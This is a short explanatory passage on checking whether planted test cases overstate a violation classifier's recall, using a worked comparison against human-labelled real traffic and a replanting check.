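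Comparing recall on planted cases with recall on a small human-labelled sample can reveal whether the planted cases are too easy or the classifier recognises them as tests. Suppose the classifier catches 190 of 200 planted violations but only 30 of 40 that reviewers found in random traffic. The gap of 20 percentage points is nearly three standard errors, so the planted cases probably overstate recall. To learn why, the team can replant some real violations with only the names and dates changed. If the classifier catches invented violations but misses replanted ones of the same kind, the invented ones are probably too easy or too recognisable.
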